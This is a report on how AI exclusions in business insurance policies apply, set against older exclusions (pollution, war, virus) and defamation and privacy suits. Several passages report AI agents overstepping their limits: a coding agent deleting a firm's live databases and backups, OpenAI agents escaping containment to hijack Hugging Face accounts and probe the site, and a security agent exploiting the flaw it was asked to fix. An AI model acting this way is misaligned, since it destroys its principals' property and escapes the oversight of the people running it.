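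A firm in OpenAI's position may therefore have little cover even without an AI exclusion. Adding Berkley's exclusion to the E&O policy would remove the rest, including cover for claims of human carelessness, because a failure to contain AI agents still arises out of AI. The harm requires both poor containment and agents that escape it, which supports Studer's view that the causes are inseparable, though nobody would need to separate them under Berkley's exclusion.

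An insurer that sells errors and omissions cover to an AI developer is unlikely to exclude the developer's whole business. National Law Review presumes that policies for AI vendors do not exclude losses caused by AI. Broad exclusions are a bigger threat to ordinary firms that use AI agents than to AI developers.

In April 2026, a coding agent run by one such firm, PocketOS Software, deleted the firm's live databases and their backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that the newest surviving copy was three months old. Because the agent used valid credentials, a cyber policy that requires unauthorised access may not pay. Cover for system failure looks more promising for PocketOS than for OpenAI, because the damage was to PocketOS's own systems.

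Reuters gives a similar example, in which a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws and the agent exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance seller Armilla AI, told Reuters that cyber policies will cover some losses from agents. He thinks cases with no conventional attacker are harder.

The number of attacks an insurer counts can matter as much as their cause. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. An insurer might treat the activity in May and July as one event or as several. Stewarts warns that this choice can make cover very valuable or worthless, because it affects the limit and the number of deductibles (the part of each loss that the policyholder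 bears).

Suppose AI agents break into a company 20 times, each intrusion costs $50,000, and the policy has a $100,000 deductible for each event. The insurer pays $900,000 of the $1 million loss if the intrusions count as one event, and nothing if they count as 20. The same problem arises with human hackers, and removing AI exclusions would not solve it.

### Wolf River Electric's suit against Google

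Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had searched for the company on Google and read that it had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. Bensinger reports in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* that the government had never sued the company. The false statements appeared in the AI-written results at the top of the page. Wolf River tried to correct them with Google's tools, failed, and sued Google for defamation.

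In April 2026 aicentral reported that Wolf River was seeking more than $110 million. The company alleges that the statements cost it $25 million in sales during 2024.

In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of a similar suit by the author James Keene go ahead, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene alleges that Google's AI summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a German court found that the summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams.

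The standard US general liability form excludes defamation by internet search companies, so adding an AI exclusion would not reduce a search company's defamation cover under that policy. The company would need media liability insurance or an E&O policy that covers what it publishes.

An ordinary business has more to lose. Suppose a roofing firm's website chatbot tells a visitor that Wolf River has settled with the attorney general, and Wolf River sues the roofer. Without an AI exclusion, the roofer's general liability insurer would normally pay for the defence, and for damages up to the policy limit. With either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 in the policy, the roofer would probably have to pay for both.

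AI is fairly easy to separate from the other causes here. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026) describes a Utah man's suit over sex crime allegations, and explains that plaintiffs in these cases usually say the AI made up the statement itself rather than repeating someone else's mistake. The causes would be harder to separate if a newspaper had published a false report and the AI had summarized it accurately.

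Human decisions came between the AI's output and the liability in both the Wolf River case and a fraud against the engineering firm Arup, so aicentral goes too far in saying that none did. Wolf River's customers decided to cancel, and Arup's employees approved a £20 million transfer after a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues. A First Nation in Canada also cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing a false AI summary that called him a sex offender. He is seeking at least $1.5 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. But defamation usually does its damage through people who believe a false statement and act on it, and their decisions do not make it any less clear who or what wrote the statement.

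A 1996 US law largely protects websites from liability for what other people write on them. Moody's Analytics, in a report cited by Hindustan Times, thinks this protection may be less useful to AI companies because they materially contribute to the content. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to argue that the software composed the statement, which is also what an insurer needs to show if the policy excludes generative AI.

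This affects defence costs too. Unlike the complaint about the falling bookcase, a complaint about a chatbot's false statement will almost certainly mention the AI, so the insurer can refuse to defend from the start. The firm must then pay for its own defence, which can be expensive even if the suit fails. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected the suit in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the chatbot, but by then the case had lasted about two years.

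An older exclusion could also leave the roofer without cover. The standard general liability policy does not cover defamation that the policyholder knows is false when publishing it. Keene alleges that Google kept publishing false statements long after he told the company about them. If Wolf River complained to the roofer and the roofer left the chatbot running unchanged, the roofer's insurer could try to rely on this exclusion whether or not the policy mentioned AI.

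Wolf River's own insurance probably would not replace the lost sales. Property insurance normally covers lost income only after physical damage, and a cyber policy usually requires a problem with a computer system that the business relies on. Wolf River's computers were working. The company's best chance of recovering its losses is to sue, so the defendant's insurance matters to the victim too, particularly if the defendant is a small business, such as a roofer, with far less money than Google to pay damages.

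### The medical note: a lawyers' hypothetical

The case that best fits Studer's description is a hypothetical one in which an AI scribe's false note leads to a fatal misdiagnosis. The lawyers who invented it for National Law Review compare two versions. In one, the physician reads the note and misses the error. In the other, nobody checks the note, and the error goes straight into a prescription or triggers an automatic decision in the emergency department.

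If the physician reads the note, both errors contribute to the death. The patient would probably have lived if the scribe had written an accurate note or the physician had spotted the mistake. There is no precise way to measure how much of the death each error caused, though juries in many US states do assign percentages of fault to different defendants. Those percentages determine how much each defendant pays the family, not whether an insurance exclusion applies, and a death is hard to divide into an insured part and an uninsured part.

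Without an AI exclusion, the malpractice policy should pay in the first version. The lawyers leave the second version open, because the policy covers professional services and no professional made the final error. The family could still argue that the clinic was negligent in letting the tool issue prescriptions unchecked. That argument would rest on a human decision, although the clinic may have made it months before the patient arrived.

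The table compares the malpractice cover in both versions. The exclusion in the middle row is a simplified example, and the one in the last row uses the lead-in wording from Hamilton's policies.

| Malpractice policy | Physician reads the note and misses the error | Error passes straight into a prescription |
|---|---|---|
| No AI exclusion | Should pay | Uncertain, but stronger if the clinic was careless in setting up the tool |
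| Excludes claims "for" errors by AI | Disputed, because the family can sue over the physician's own mistake | Probably does not pay |
| Excludes claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI | Does not pay | Does not pay |

Unbundling is a problem mainly in the middle row, where the parties can argue about which mistake the claim is about. The exclusion in the last row removes cover even when a physician was plainly at fault. Marsh's warnings about disputes and gaps are both sound here, but they apply to different clauses.

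The broadest exclusion also applies equally to a clinic that reviews every note and one that reviews none. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that insurers are beginning to distinguish between supervised and autonomous AI when they decide what to cover. That distinction doesn't affect whether the clinic has cover if its policy excludes any use of AI.

The clinic's other policies offer limited help. The general liability insurer could already refuse under the exclusion for professional services, and CG 40 47 would give it a second reason. Cyber wording varies, and a broad policy might cover a faulty note. The scribe's vendor may have E&O insurance, but the clinic would first have to make a claim against the vendor, and their contract may cap what the vendor owes.

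A clinic whose policy has no AI exclusion could still have its coverage challenged. National Law Review warns that if a firm describes its use of AI inaccurately on its insurance application, the insurer may try to cancel the policy retroactively after a serious claim. A practice manager who doesn't know about the scribe could give an inaccurate answer without realizing it.

### The recordings from Meta's smart glasses

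In July 2026 an insurer in the Travelers group asked a federal court in California to rule that it did not have to cover a data-annotation company, a business that labels recordings, images or text so that AI models can learn from them. The company was accused of using private recordings from Meta's smart glasses to train AI models. Patti (2026) reports that the insurer relied on a provision that bars cover for the wrongful collection of protected personal information. That exclusion applies to privacy claims whether or not they involve AI.

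The description fits Samasource, known as Sama. Two proposed class actions from March 2026, *Beltran et al v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) and *Stearns v Meta Samasource and Luxottica complaint* (2026), name it as a defendant alongside Meta and the glasses company Luxottica. According to *Meta AI Glasses* (Madoff, 2026), Sama's annotators in Nairobi told Swedish newspapers that they had watched people undressing, having sex and using the bathroom, and had seen bank documents and private messages. They also described recordings of a spouse changing clothes after someone had left the glasses on a bedside table. Madoff's law firm represents plaintiffs in class actions.

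Many people may have claims. Meta and Luxottica had sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses by the end of 2025. The privacy litigation against Meta has since grown to include bystanders, who never agreed to be recorded, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*.

Jones Day and National Law Review note that some privacy claims fall under general liability, cyber or E&O policies. But if the Travelers insurer is right, the annotation company has a coverage gap that wasn't caused by an AI exclusion. The July filing gives only the insurer's side, and the court may disagree.

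AI is easy to separate from the cause of this harm. The recordings were collected to train AI, but people watched them. A woman filmed in her bedroom would suffer the same invasion of privacy if the annotators had been checking the camera's quality. Berkley's exclusion would probably still apply, because it includes claims arising out of the "development" of AI. This counts against Studer's explanation but supports his conclusion, since a broad exclusion can remove cover for a harm in which AI was only the purpose of the work.

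CG 40 47 is less certain to apply. The insurer would have to show that the recordings were used to train generative AI, and that the invasion of privacy arose out of that system rather than out of people watching the videos. If the older exclusion already removes the cover, adding an AI exclusion would make the policy look worse without changing what the insurer pays.

### Other gaps without an AI exclusion

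Other long-standing exclusions could have the same effect. Hunton lists exclusions for contractual liability and intellectual property, among others, and the bodily injury exclusion in D&O policies. The contractual liability exclusion might apply to a chatbot's promises. Air Canada had to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had invented for a passenger. If a chatbot made the same mistake with thousands of customers, an insurer might treat the cost as a debt the company owed under its contracts and refuse to pay. The bodily injury exclusion could matter if a chatbot gave dangerous advice, a user died and shareholders sued the directors over the fall in the share price. The insurer could argue that the shareholders' claim arose out of the death.

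A policyholder can also lose because a claim falls outside the policy's basic cover, regardless of any exclusions. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Superior Court ruled that several insurers did not have to defend Meta against thousands of suits over harm to children from its social media platforms, according to Husch Blackwell's *Insurers Not Obligated to Defend Meta in Youth Social Media Lawsuits* (2026). The court reasoned that Meta had intended its design choices, so the resulting harm was not an accident and the allegations fell outside the cover.

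The suits were about social media design, but the reasoning could extend to AI products. A developer chooses how its chatbot behaves, just as Meta chose features that kept people on its platforms. An insurer could argue that any harm from those choices is not an accident, so a general liability policy would not cover it even if the policy never mentioned AI.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance coverage for emerging AI and social media liabilities* criticizes the ruling. Most courts accept that an intentional act can lead to an accident if nobody expected or intended the harm, and the law firm sees no clear reason to treat software design differently from the design of any other product. A company that makes ladders also designs them intentionally, and its insurer still pays when one collapses.

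## How courts have read other broad exclusions

Marsh's second claim is that broad AI exclusions will lead to disputes. In July 2026, McMullin remarked that no leading case had interpreted one, and no ruling seems to have changed that since. *Insurer Lessons From 1st Wave Of GenAI Coverage Rulings* (Polster and Lentini, 2026) opens with a March decision in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, but that decision concerns evidence about a health insurer's own use of AI. On 3 December, Stewarts still thought it "remains to be seen" how traditional insurance will respond to losses involving AI.

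The lack of rulings is weak evidence either way, because ISO's forms are less than a year old and coverage cases are slow. The malware in the Merck case, described below, struck in June 2017, and the appeals court ruled in May 2023. McMullin told Insurance Journal that she expects the first lawsuits over AI exclusions to involve E&O and D&O policies. Until courts rule on AI exclusions, the best evidence comes from their rulings on older broad exclusions.

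### Rules that favour the policyholder

State law governs most US insurance contracts, so the rules vary, but most states share a few. Courts read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, even if the insurer's reading is just as sensible. They usually justify this on the grounds that the insurer wrote the contract and could have made it clearer. Courts also read exclusions narrowly. According to Policyholder Pulse, the insurer must show that a claim "plainly and clearly" falls within one. If the exclusion has a carve-back, many states then require the policyholder to prove that the carve-back applies.

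In *Paloma Resources v. Axis*, a 2025 case that Hunton's lawyers summarize in National Law Review, an insurer refused a claim under an intellectual property exclusion. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the word "the" before "misappropriation of ideas or trade secrets" made it unclear whether "actual or alleged" applied to that phrase, so it adopted the policyholder's reading. Berkley's and Hamilton's AI exclusions also use "actual or alleged", so their grammar may matter as much as their definitions of AI.

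Courts can also reject a reading of an exclusion because no ordinary buyer would expect it. In February 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts held that no reasonable policyholder would think a broad exclusion in a real estate firm's policy applied to a copyright claim. Mondaq's *Judge Applies Well Established Rules of Policy Interpretation* reports that the insurer had to defend the firm and also pay its legal fees in the coverage dispute.

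The rule about ambiguity helps some large companies less. Many courts hesitate to apply it when a policyholder with its own lawyers negotiated the wording, and it makes little sense when the policyholder's broker wrote the clause. A client that accepts a broker's custom AI exclusion may therefore give up an advantage it would have had with ISO's form.

An insurer's duty to defend is broader than its duty to pay damages, and it usually depends on what the complaint alleges. The Delaware Superior Court's *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), the ruling against Meta, sets out the test under California law. The policyholder only has to show that the claim may fall within the policy, while the insurer has to prove that it cannot. If the answer depends on a disputed fact, the insurer has to defend. Whether an employee or an AI tool wrote a faulty instruction would often be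 such a fact.

When a policy may cover only some of the claims in a suit, an insurer that has to defend the whole suit can sometimes recover part of the cost from the policyholder, depending on the state. California's Supreme Court held in *Buss v. Superior Court* (1997) that the insurer can seek repayment of costs that relate only to claims the policy could never have covered. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected such repayments in 2005 unless the policy provides for them.

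Finally, policyholders argue that the exclusion makes the cover illusory, meaning the firm has paid for insurance that covers almost nothing. Policyholder Pulse argues that as AI spreads through marketing, hiring and logistics, nearly every claim will have some link to it, so a broad exclusion would "swallow" the policy. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government give the example of a professional firm that uses AI to write its marketing materials. A client later sues for malpractice, and the insurer refuses to pay because the claim is connected in some way to AI.

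This argument is harder to win than those examples suggest. Courts usually ask whether the exclusion removes virtually all of the cover, and a general liability policy with CG 40 47 still pays when a customer slips on a wet floor. The argument is stronger for a software company whose products all contain AI and whose E&O policy excludes it. It would also get stronger with time if Policyholder Pulse is right about how far AI will spread, so a clause that is enforceable in 2026 could be illusory by 2032.

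### How insurers win anyway

Policyholder Pulse and the Bloomberg Government article were written by people who represent policyholders, and their accounts of the rules leave out many of the cases that insurers win. Courts apply the rule about ambiguity only if they find an ambiguity, and many consider "arising out of" clear and very broad. In New York, the phrase ordinarily means originating from, incident to, or having connection with something.

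A broad exclusion can bar coverage even when a policyholder is sued for its own carelessness, as in *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing* (1996). A woman who was assaulted in a New York apartment building sued the owner for poor security. The owner's policy excluded claims "based on" assault. The owner argued that she was suing over negligence, but New York's highest court held that the exclusion applied because she would have had no claim without the assault.

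An insurer could use the same reasoning when a client sues an accountancy firm for failing to supervise its chatbot, because without the chatbot's mistake there would be no claim.

In *Utica National v. American Indemnity* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court considered a clinic's insurance policy that excluded injuries "due to" professional services. Patients had caught hepatitis C from a contaminated anaesthetic. The court held that "due to" requires a more direct link than "arising out of", so the exclusion did not apply merely because the patients were infected while receiving medical care. An insurer that wants a wide AI exclusion in Texas therefore has a good reason to use "arising out of", as both ISO and Berkley did.

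### Pollution: the same gas in different states

In the mid-1980s insurers began to use the absolute pollution exclusion. The usual version removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" the discharge, dispersal, release or escape of pollutants. It defines pollutants as any irritant or contaminant, including smoke, fumes and chemicals. Insurers feared the cost of cleaning up industrial waste, but the definition also fits many household products.

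In *American States v. Koloms* (1997), a furnace in an Illinois commercial building gave off carbon monoxide, and people who worked there fell ill and sued the owners. The insurer argued that the pollution exclusion applied because carbon monoxide is a harmful gas. The Illinois Supreme Court looked at why insurers had introduced the exclusion and limited it to traditional environmental pollution. It worried that a literal reading could exclude even an allergic reaction to chlorine in a swimming pool.

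California's Supreme Court took a similar view in *MacKinnon v. Truck Insurance Exchange* (2003). A landlord had hired a pest control company to get rid of wasps, and a tenant died. Her parents sued, alleging that the pesticide had killed her. The court decided that an ordinary person would not describe spraying an apartment building for wasps as pollution, so the landlord was covered.

Other states apply the words literally. The Texas Supreme Court did so in 1995 after a crane at a refinery dropped its load on a pipe and released a cloud of acid over the neighbourhood. That looks like pollution on any reading, but Georgia's Supreme Court went further in *Reed v. Auto-Owners* (2008). A tenant said carbon monoxide had poisoned her because her landlord had not kept the house in good repair. The court held that the exclusion applied, so the landlord had no cover for much the same accident that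 was covered in Illinois.

Courts are still deciding pollution exclusion cases about 40 years after insurers introduced the absolute exclusion. In February 2025, Alaska's Supreme Court considered a case of carbon monoxide poisoning from a badly installed water heater, similar to cases many other courts had already heard. National Law Review reports that the court found a "total" pollution exclusion in a homeowner's policy did not apply, because the homeowner could reasonably expect cover for such an accident.

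This history supports Marsh's forecast, because a short, broad clause led to decades of litigation and the result still depends on the state. ISO's standard form now has an exception for fumes from equipment that heats a building, which prevents some of these disputes. ISO's AI forms have no comparable exception yet.

### War: Merck's $1.4 billion claim

In June 2017, hackers put malware called NotPetya into an update for Ukrainian accounting software. The malware spread around the world and damaged more than 40,000 computers at Merck, the American drug company. The United States and several allies blamed the Russian military. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies with total limits of $1.75 billion.

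The policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. The insurers argued that an attack by Russia's military was hostile, whatever weapon it used. In May 2023 a New Jersey appeal court held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to a cyberattack on a company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers. Some insurers had settled by then, leaving about $700 million of cover in dispute. The others settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

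Merck won partly because insurers had used similar exclusion wording for decades, courts had always applied it to armed conflict, and the insurers had not updated it to address hacking. A policyholder with a chatbot claim can't make the same argument, because insurers wrote the new AI exclusions with chatbots in mind. That argument might work in a few years for some kind of AI that nobody imagined when the policy began.

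Such a victory may not protect policyholders for long. Insurers responded with the exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks that are now common in cyber policies. A company that suffered losses like NotPetya's today would have to argue about those exclusions instead.

### Viruses: the exclusion that mostly held

After the SARS outbreak, ISO introduced an exclusion in 2006 for loss from any virus or bacterium that can cause illness. It attracted little attention until 2020, when governments closed shops and restaurants during the Covid-19 pandemic and their owners claimed for lost income under their property policies.

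Owners whose policies had the virus exclusion mostly lost. Mudpie, a children's shop in San Francisco, argued that government orders had caused its losses rather than the virus. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2021 because the virus was the reason for the orders. A few owners did better, usually because their policies had unusual wording, but most judges thought the exclusion clearly covered the coronavirus.

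Many other policies had no virus exclusion, and those policyholders also sued. They usually lost, because most US courts decided that a closed restaurant had not suffered the "direct physical loss or damage" that property insurance requires. The pandemic therefore allows a rough comparison between policies that excluded a risk and policies that did not mention it. Both led to lawsuits, but judges could end them more simply when the policy had an exclusion.

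Policies that expressly cover a risk can also lead to disputes. Life Time, a chain of fitness clubs, had cover for communicable disease with a $1 million sublimit. Its insurer, Zurich, argued that the pandemic was one event, so it owed at most $1 million. In August 2025 the Minnesota Court of Appeals counted each government closure order as a separate event, National Law Review reports. That gave Life Time 29 limits, worth up to $29 million in total.

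Marsh's forecast therefore needs a qualification. Businesses sue over large losses whatever their policies contain, especially when thousands suffer the same loss at once. A broad exclusion leads to more disputes only if people can reasonably disagree about what it excludes.

### English law when a loss has two causes

London insurers write a lot of international business, so English law matters too. Its well-known rule for losses with two causes is bad for a policyholder with an AI exclusion.

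*Wayne Tank v Employers Liability* (1974) concerned a fire at a plasticine factory where Wayne Tank had installed a system to store and carry hot wax. The system used plastic pipe that could not stand the heat, and somebody switched it on overnight and left it unattended before anyone had tested it. Wayne Tank's liability policy excluded damage caused by the nature of goods the company supplied, such as the pipe, but not damage caused by carelessness. The Court of Appeal thought the pipe was the main cause, and added that the insurer could rely on the exclusion even if the two causes had been equally important.

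However, an insurer can have to pay when the policy covers one cause of a loss and doesn't mention the other. In a 1987 case about the yacht *Miss Jay Jay*, rough seas and poor design together damaged the hull. The policy covered damage from rough seas and did not exclude poor design, so the insurer had to pay.

Suppose an AI tool invents figures in a London consultancy's report to a client, a partner fails to check them, and a judge finds that both errors were equally effective causes of the client's loss. The insurer pays if the policy covers negligence and doesn't mention AI, but normally owes nothing if the policy excludes losses caused by AI, even though the partner was just as much at fault. Nobody has to separate the effects of the two errors, but the exclusion leaves a large gap in cover.

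The UK Supreme Court discussed these rules in *FCA v Arch* (2021), a test case that the financial regulator brought against eight insurers over pandemic losses. Some of the policies covered losses from cases of a serious disease within a set distance, often 25 miles. The insurers argued that no local outbreak had caused the national lockdown, because the government would have imposed it anyway. The court decided that every case of Covid-19 in the country was an equally effective cause of the lockdown, so the local cases were enough to trigger cover.

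Policyholders won that argument, but insurers could try to use it to enforce AI exclusions. If a cause counts even when the loss would have happened without it, a minor contribution from AI might be enough to trigger an exclusion. The court stressed, however, that the answer depends on the meaning of the particular policy. It found this reading sensible for insurance against a disease that spreads widely, but a judge might well reject it for an exclusion that would remove most of a professional firm's cover.

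California's rule for liability policies is close to the opposite of *Wayne Tank*. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed the trigger of his pistol to make it fire more easily. He then drove off the road while hunting rabbits and hit a bump, and the gun went off, injuring a passenger. His homeowner's policy excluded injuries from the use of a car. California's Supreme Court held that he was covered because filing the trigger was a separate act of negligence that didn't involve the car.

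That may not help the consultancy in California. The partner's failure to check the figures was harmful only because the AI had invented them, so an insurer would argue the two errors were not separate. The consultancy would have a better case if the partner had also misread the client's accounts and that error alone could have caused the loss.

### What a mixed suit costs

Most business lawsuits contain several complaints, and AI may be relevant to only some of them. Suppose a client sues a recruitment agency, alleging that the agency's AI tool invented references for some candidates and that its staff forgot to check whether others had the right licences. The agency spends $600,000 on its defence and settles for $2 million. Everyone agrees that 40% of the settlement is for the invented references.

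The agency's E&O policy has a high enough limit and no deductible. If an AI exclusion in the policy applies to the claims about references, the agency has to pay $800,000 of the settlement. Its share of the defence costs depends on the type of policy. If the insurer has a duty to defend, it normally pays all of them. Some E&O policies and many D&O policies instead require the insurer to reimburse defence costs and allow it to split them between covered and excluded claims. The table assumes the insurer splits them in the same proportion as the settlement.

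| Policy | Insurer pays for defence | Insurer pays toward settlement | Agency pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI exclusion | $600,000 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| AI exclusion, duty to defend | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |
| AI exclusion, defence costs split | $360,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,040,000 |
| AI exclusion that applies to the whole suit | $0 | $0 | $2,600,000 |

The duty to defend is worth $240,000 to the agency here, but in California the agency may have to give some of that back. If the lawyers spent $90,000 solely on the references, the insurer could ask for that amount back, which would leave the agency paying $890,000. The insurer could not ask for the cost of work that helped with both parts of the suit, such as interviewing the agency's managers.

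The two sides would probably argue about the 40%. Every ten percentage points are worth $200,000 under the duty to defend and $260,000 under the policy that splits costs, because there the percentage also determines who pays the lawyers. Settlements rarely specify how much is for each complaint, so the insurer and the agency would have to work it out afterwards, perhaps with experts. Studer expects this "unbundling", which would happen even if nobody disputed what the exclusion meant.

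Some courts reduce the problem by requiring the insurer to pay the whole settlement unless the excluded claims made it larger. Delaware's Supreme Court approved this approach for a D&O policy in *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021). If the client would have insisted on $2 million for the missing licences alone, the insurer would owe all of it.

The most money is at stake when the insurer argues that the exclusion applies to everything. It might point out that the agency used the same AI tool to schedule the staff who forgot to check the licences. If it wins on the words "arising out of" or "in any way involving", it saves $1.8 million compared with the second row of the table. An insurer could rationally spend a few hundred thousand dollars on that argument even if it thought it had only a one in three chance of winning.

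### Which precedent AI exclusions resemble

The pollution exclusion is the closest match for the broad AI exclusions. Both combine the phrase "arising out of" with a definition that covers ordinary things as well as the dangers that worried insurers. Carbon monoxide from a water heater fits the definition of a pollutant much as a spam filter fits Berkley's definition of AI. Insurers introduced both exclusions because they feared very large losses that they could not price. They then applied the pollution exclusion to small accidents, and may do the same with the AI exclusions.

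If courts follow Illinois and California, they will look for the purpose behind an AI exclusion and limit it to claims that fit that purpose. This may be harder than it was in the pollution cases. People had a fairly settled idea of environmental pollution, such as a factory leaking waste into a river, and courts could use it to separate real pollution from a faulty heater. People have no such shared idea of a typical AI accident. A judge might apply the exclusion only to claims in which the AI itself made a mistake, so an accountant who used a chatbot to write a covering email would still be insured.

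What insurers told state regulators about an exclusion could help judges determine its purpose. In *Morton International v. General Accident* (1993), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to apply an earlier pollution exclusion as written because the insurance industry had misled regulators about how much cover it removed. Insurers now have to explain their AI exclusions to regulators too. If an insurer describes its exclusion as a modest clarification, a policyholder's lawyer may cite that description years later to argue against a broad reading.

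If courts follow Georgia and Texas, there may be fewer disputes over what exclusions mean, but more policyholders may be left without cover. Berkley's exclusion is the most likely to be read this way, because its list of examples leaves little doubt that Berkley meant it to be broad. A policyholder would then have to rely on the argument that the cover is illusory. Companies that operate across the country could find that courts interpret the same clause differently depending on where a lawsuit is filed.

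Narrow AI exclusions are more like the virus exclusion, because it is clearer when they apply. Nobody seriously doubted that the coronavirus was a virus, and there is little doubt that CG 40 48 applies when a firm's chatbot makes up a false statement about a competitor. Disputes over the broader CG 40 47 are most likely in marginal cases, where AI played only a small part in the loss, and the pollution exclusion also caused disputes in marginal cases.

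According to a Bloomberg Government article, insurers will probably narrow their AI exclusions over time, as they did after writing overly broad exclusions for Covid-19, cryptocurrency and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. If that happens, many disputes will be about the first versions of the AI exclusions, even after insurers have stopped selling them. Judges were still interpreting 1970s pollution exclusions in the 1990s.

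### Losing before anyone reaches an exclusion

The Delaware ruling against Meta suggests that policyholders may lack coverage even without AI exclusions. The Delaware Superior Court decided that the suits against Meta did not allege an accident, so it did not address the insurers' other arguments. The suits include about 3,400 complaints on behalf of children and 1,700 from school districts and local governments, along with claims by 43 states.

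Judge Sheldon Rennie applied a two-step test from California law. He first asked whether the complaints alleged anything other than deliberate conduct, regardless of whether Meta meant to hurt anyone. An accident would be something like a misprint in an advertisement or a slip of a chainsaw, not a deliberate design choice. He cited cases in which homeowners cut down trees on land they mistakenly believed was theirs. Courts found no accident because the homeowners meant to cut the trees.

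Rennie then asked whether something unexpected and independent had produced the harm. Meta pointed to harmful posts by its users. He answered that Meta had built its platforms to deliver other people's posts, so it was no surprise that some were harmful.

In March 2026, a California jury found Meta negligent in one of the underlying cases, and Meta asked Rennie to reconsider. The Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026) denied the request on 13 May. Under California law, a company can be negligent without causing an "accident", and the duty to defend depends on what the insurers knew when Meta first asked for cover. Chubb, one of the insurers, also wants Meta to repay the defence costs Chubb had already paid, but that claim is on hold.

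Meta appealed the ruling to the Delaware Supreme Court in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026), which reports that the lawsuits could cost social media companies as much as $400 billion. The ruling still seems to stand, since Flesch (2026), writing in *MVP* on 1 December, credited a lawyer for The Hartford with winning it and mentioned no reversal.

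Tae Andrews, a lawyer for policyholders, said in Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) that Delaware's courts have been "hollowing out" the duty to defend. Andrews pointed to a 2022 decision that Chubb did not have to defend the pharmacy chain Rite Aid against opioid suits. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Insurance Ruling Adds to Policyholder Woes on Opioids, Guns* (2026) also describes a run of losses for companies in such cases. But another court may rule differently. Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* describes a Delaware decision that lets Google argue for cover for its own social media cases in California rather than before Rennie.

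Meta's other policies may not help much. Barnes & Thornburg explains that the bodily injury exclusion in technology E&O policies typically extends to emotional distress. Media liability policies may cover distress, but usually only when the claim involves publishing. The plaintiffs have avoided suing Meta as a publisher because of the 1996 law that protects websites, so insurers can argue that the suits don't accuse Meta of publishing anything.

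Rennie's test would affect AI companies unevenly. If an AI tool leaves a safety step out of a retailer's assembly instructions, the omission is close to a misprint, and the retailer could probably show that it was an accident. A developer that designs a chatbot to keep lonely users talking probably could not.

The reasoning in Meta's case is harder to apply to AI agents, because a firm can choose to run an agent without choosing to have it break into another company. The firm could compare itself to the employer in *Ledesma*, a 2018 California case that Rennie distinguished from Meta's. That employer had carelessly hired a man who sexually assaulted a child. The assault was unexpected from the employer's point of view, so the employer could have cover. An insurer would answer that an agent is the firm's own software, and that such behaviour has been foreseeable since the break-in at Hugging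 Face.

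## How common the exclusions and the claims are

An AI exclusion costs a firm money only if the firm's policy contains one and the firm suffers a loss that the exclusion removes from coverage. Nobody has published good figures on how often either happens. The available numbers instead measure lawsuits that involve AI and forms that insurers have filed with state regulators.

### The count of filed exclusions

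Hunton reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. But according to Rosanes, Trades Coverage, a licensed seller of business insurance, found 4,078 records in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July, and 2,369 was the number already in force. The records also include E&O policies, small-business packages, and umbrella policies, which pay once a loss exceeds another policy's limit. So 2,369 is too low for all filings and probably too high for general liability alone.

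Trades Coverage took its records from SERFF, the electronic system that most states use for insurance filings, and from Florida's separate system. Insurers began filing in August 2025, a month after ISO published its forms, and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February 2026. Minnesota was the only state with no records.

A filing that is "in force" allows the insurer to use the form in that state, but it does not mean that any policy contains it. Big I calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". In some states an insurer can use a form once a set period has passed without an objection from the regulator, so it makes sense to file early. The insurer may later add the form only to the policies of customers that look risky, or to none. Aicentral reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its AI exclusions immediately.

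A single insurer may also create 150 records by filing an exclusion in 50 jurisdictions for three types of policy, so 27 such insurers could have produced nearly all of the 4,078. Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings, found that seven insurers made more than 60% of the generative AI exclusion filings between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. But insurers of that size have many customers, so if one of them decided to use its forms routinely, that could matter more than hundreds of filings by small companies.

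Insuraviews found that regulators had approved over 41% of the filings and rejected fewer than 1%. They rejected filings mostly for overly broad wording, missing or inadequate definitions, and clauses that removed the duty to defend.

The count leaves out insurers that states allow to cover unusual or difficult risks without filing their policy forms. A start-up built on AI agents may well have to buy from one of these insurers, so the count may miss some of the firms most likely to have an exclusion.

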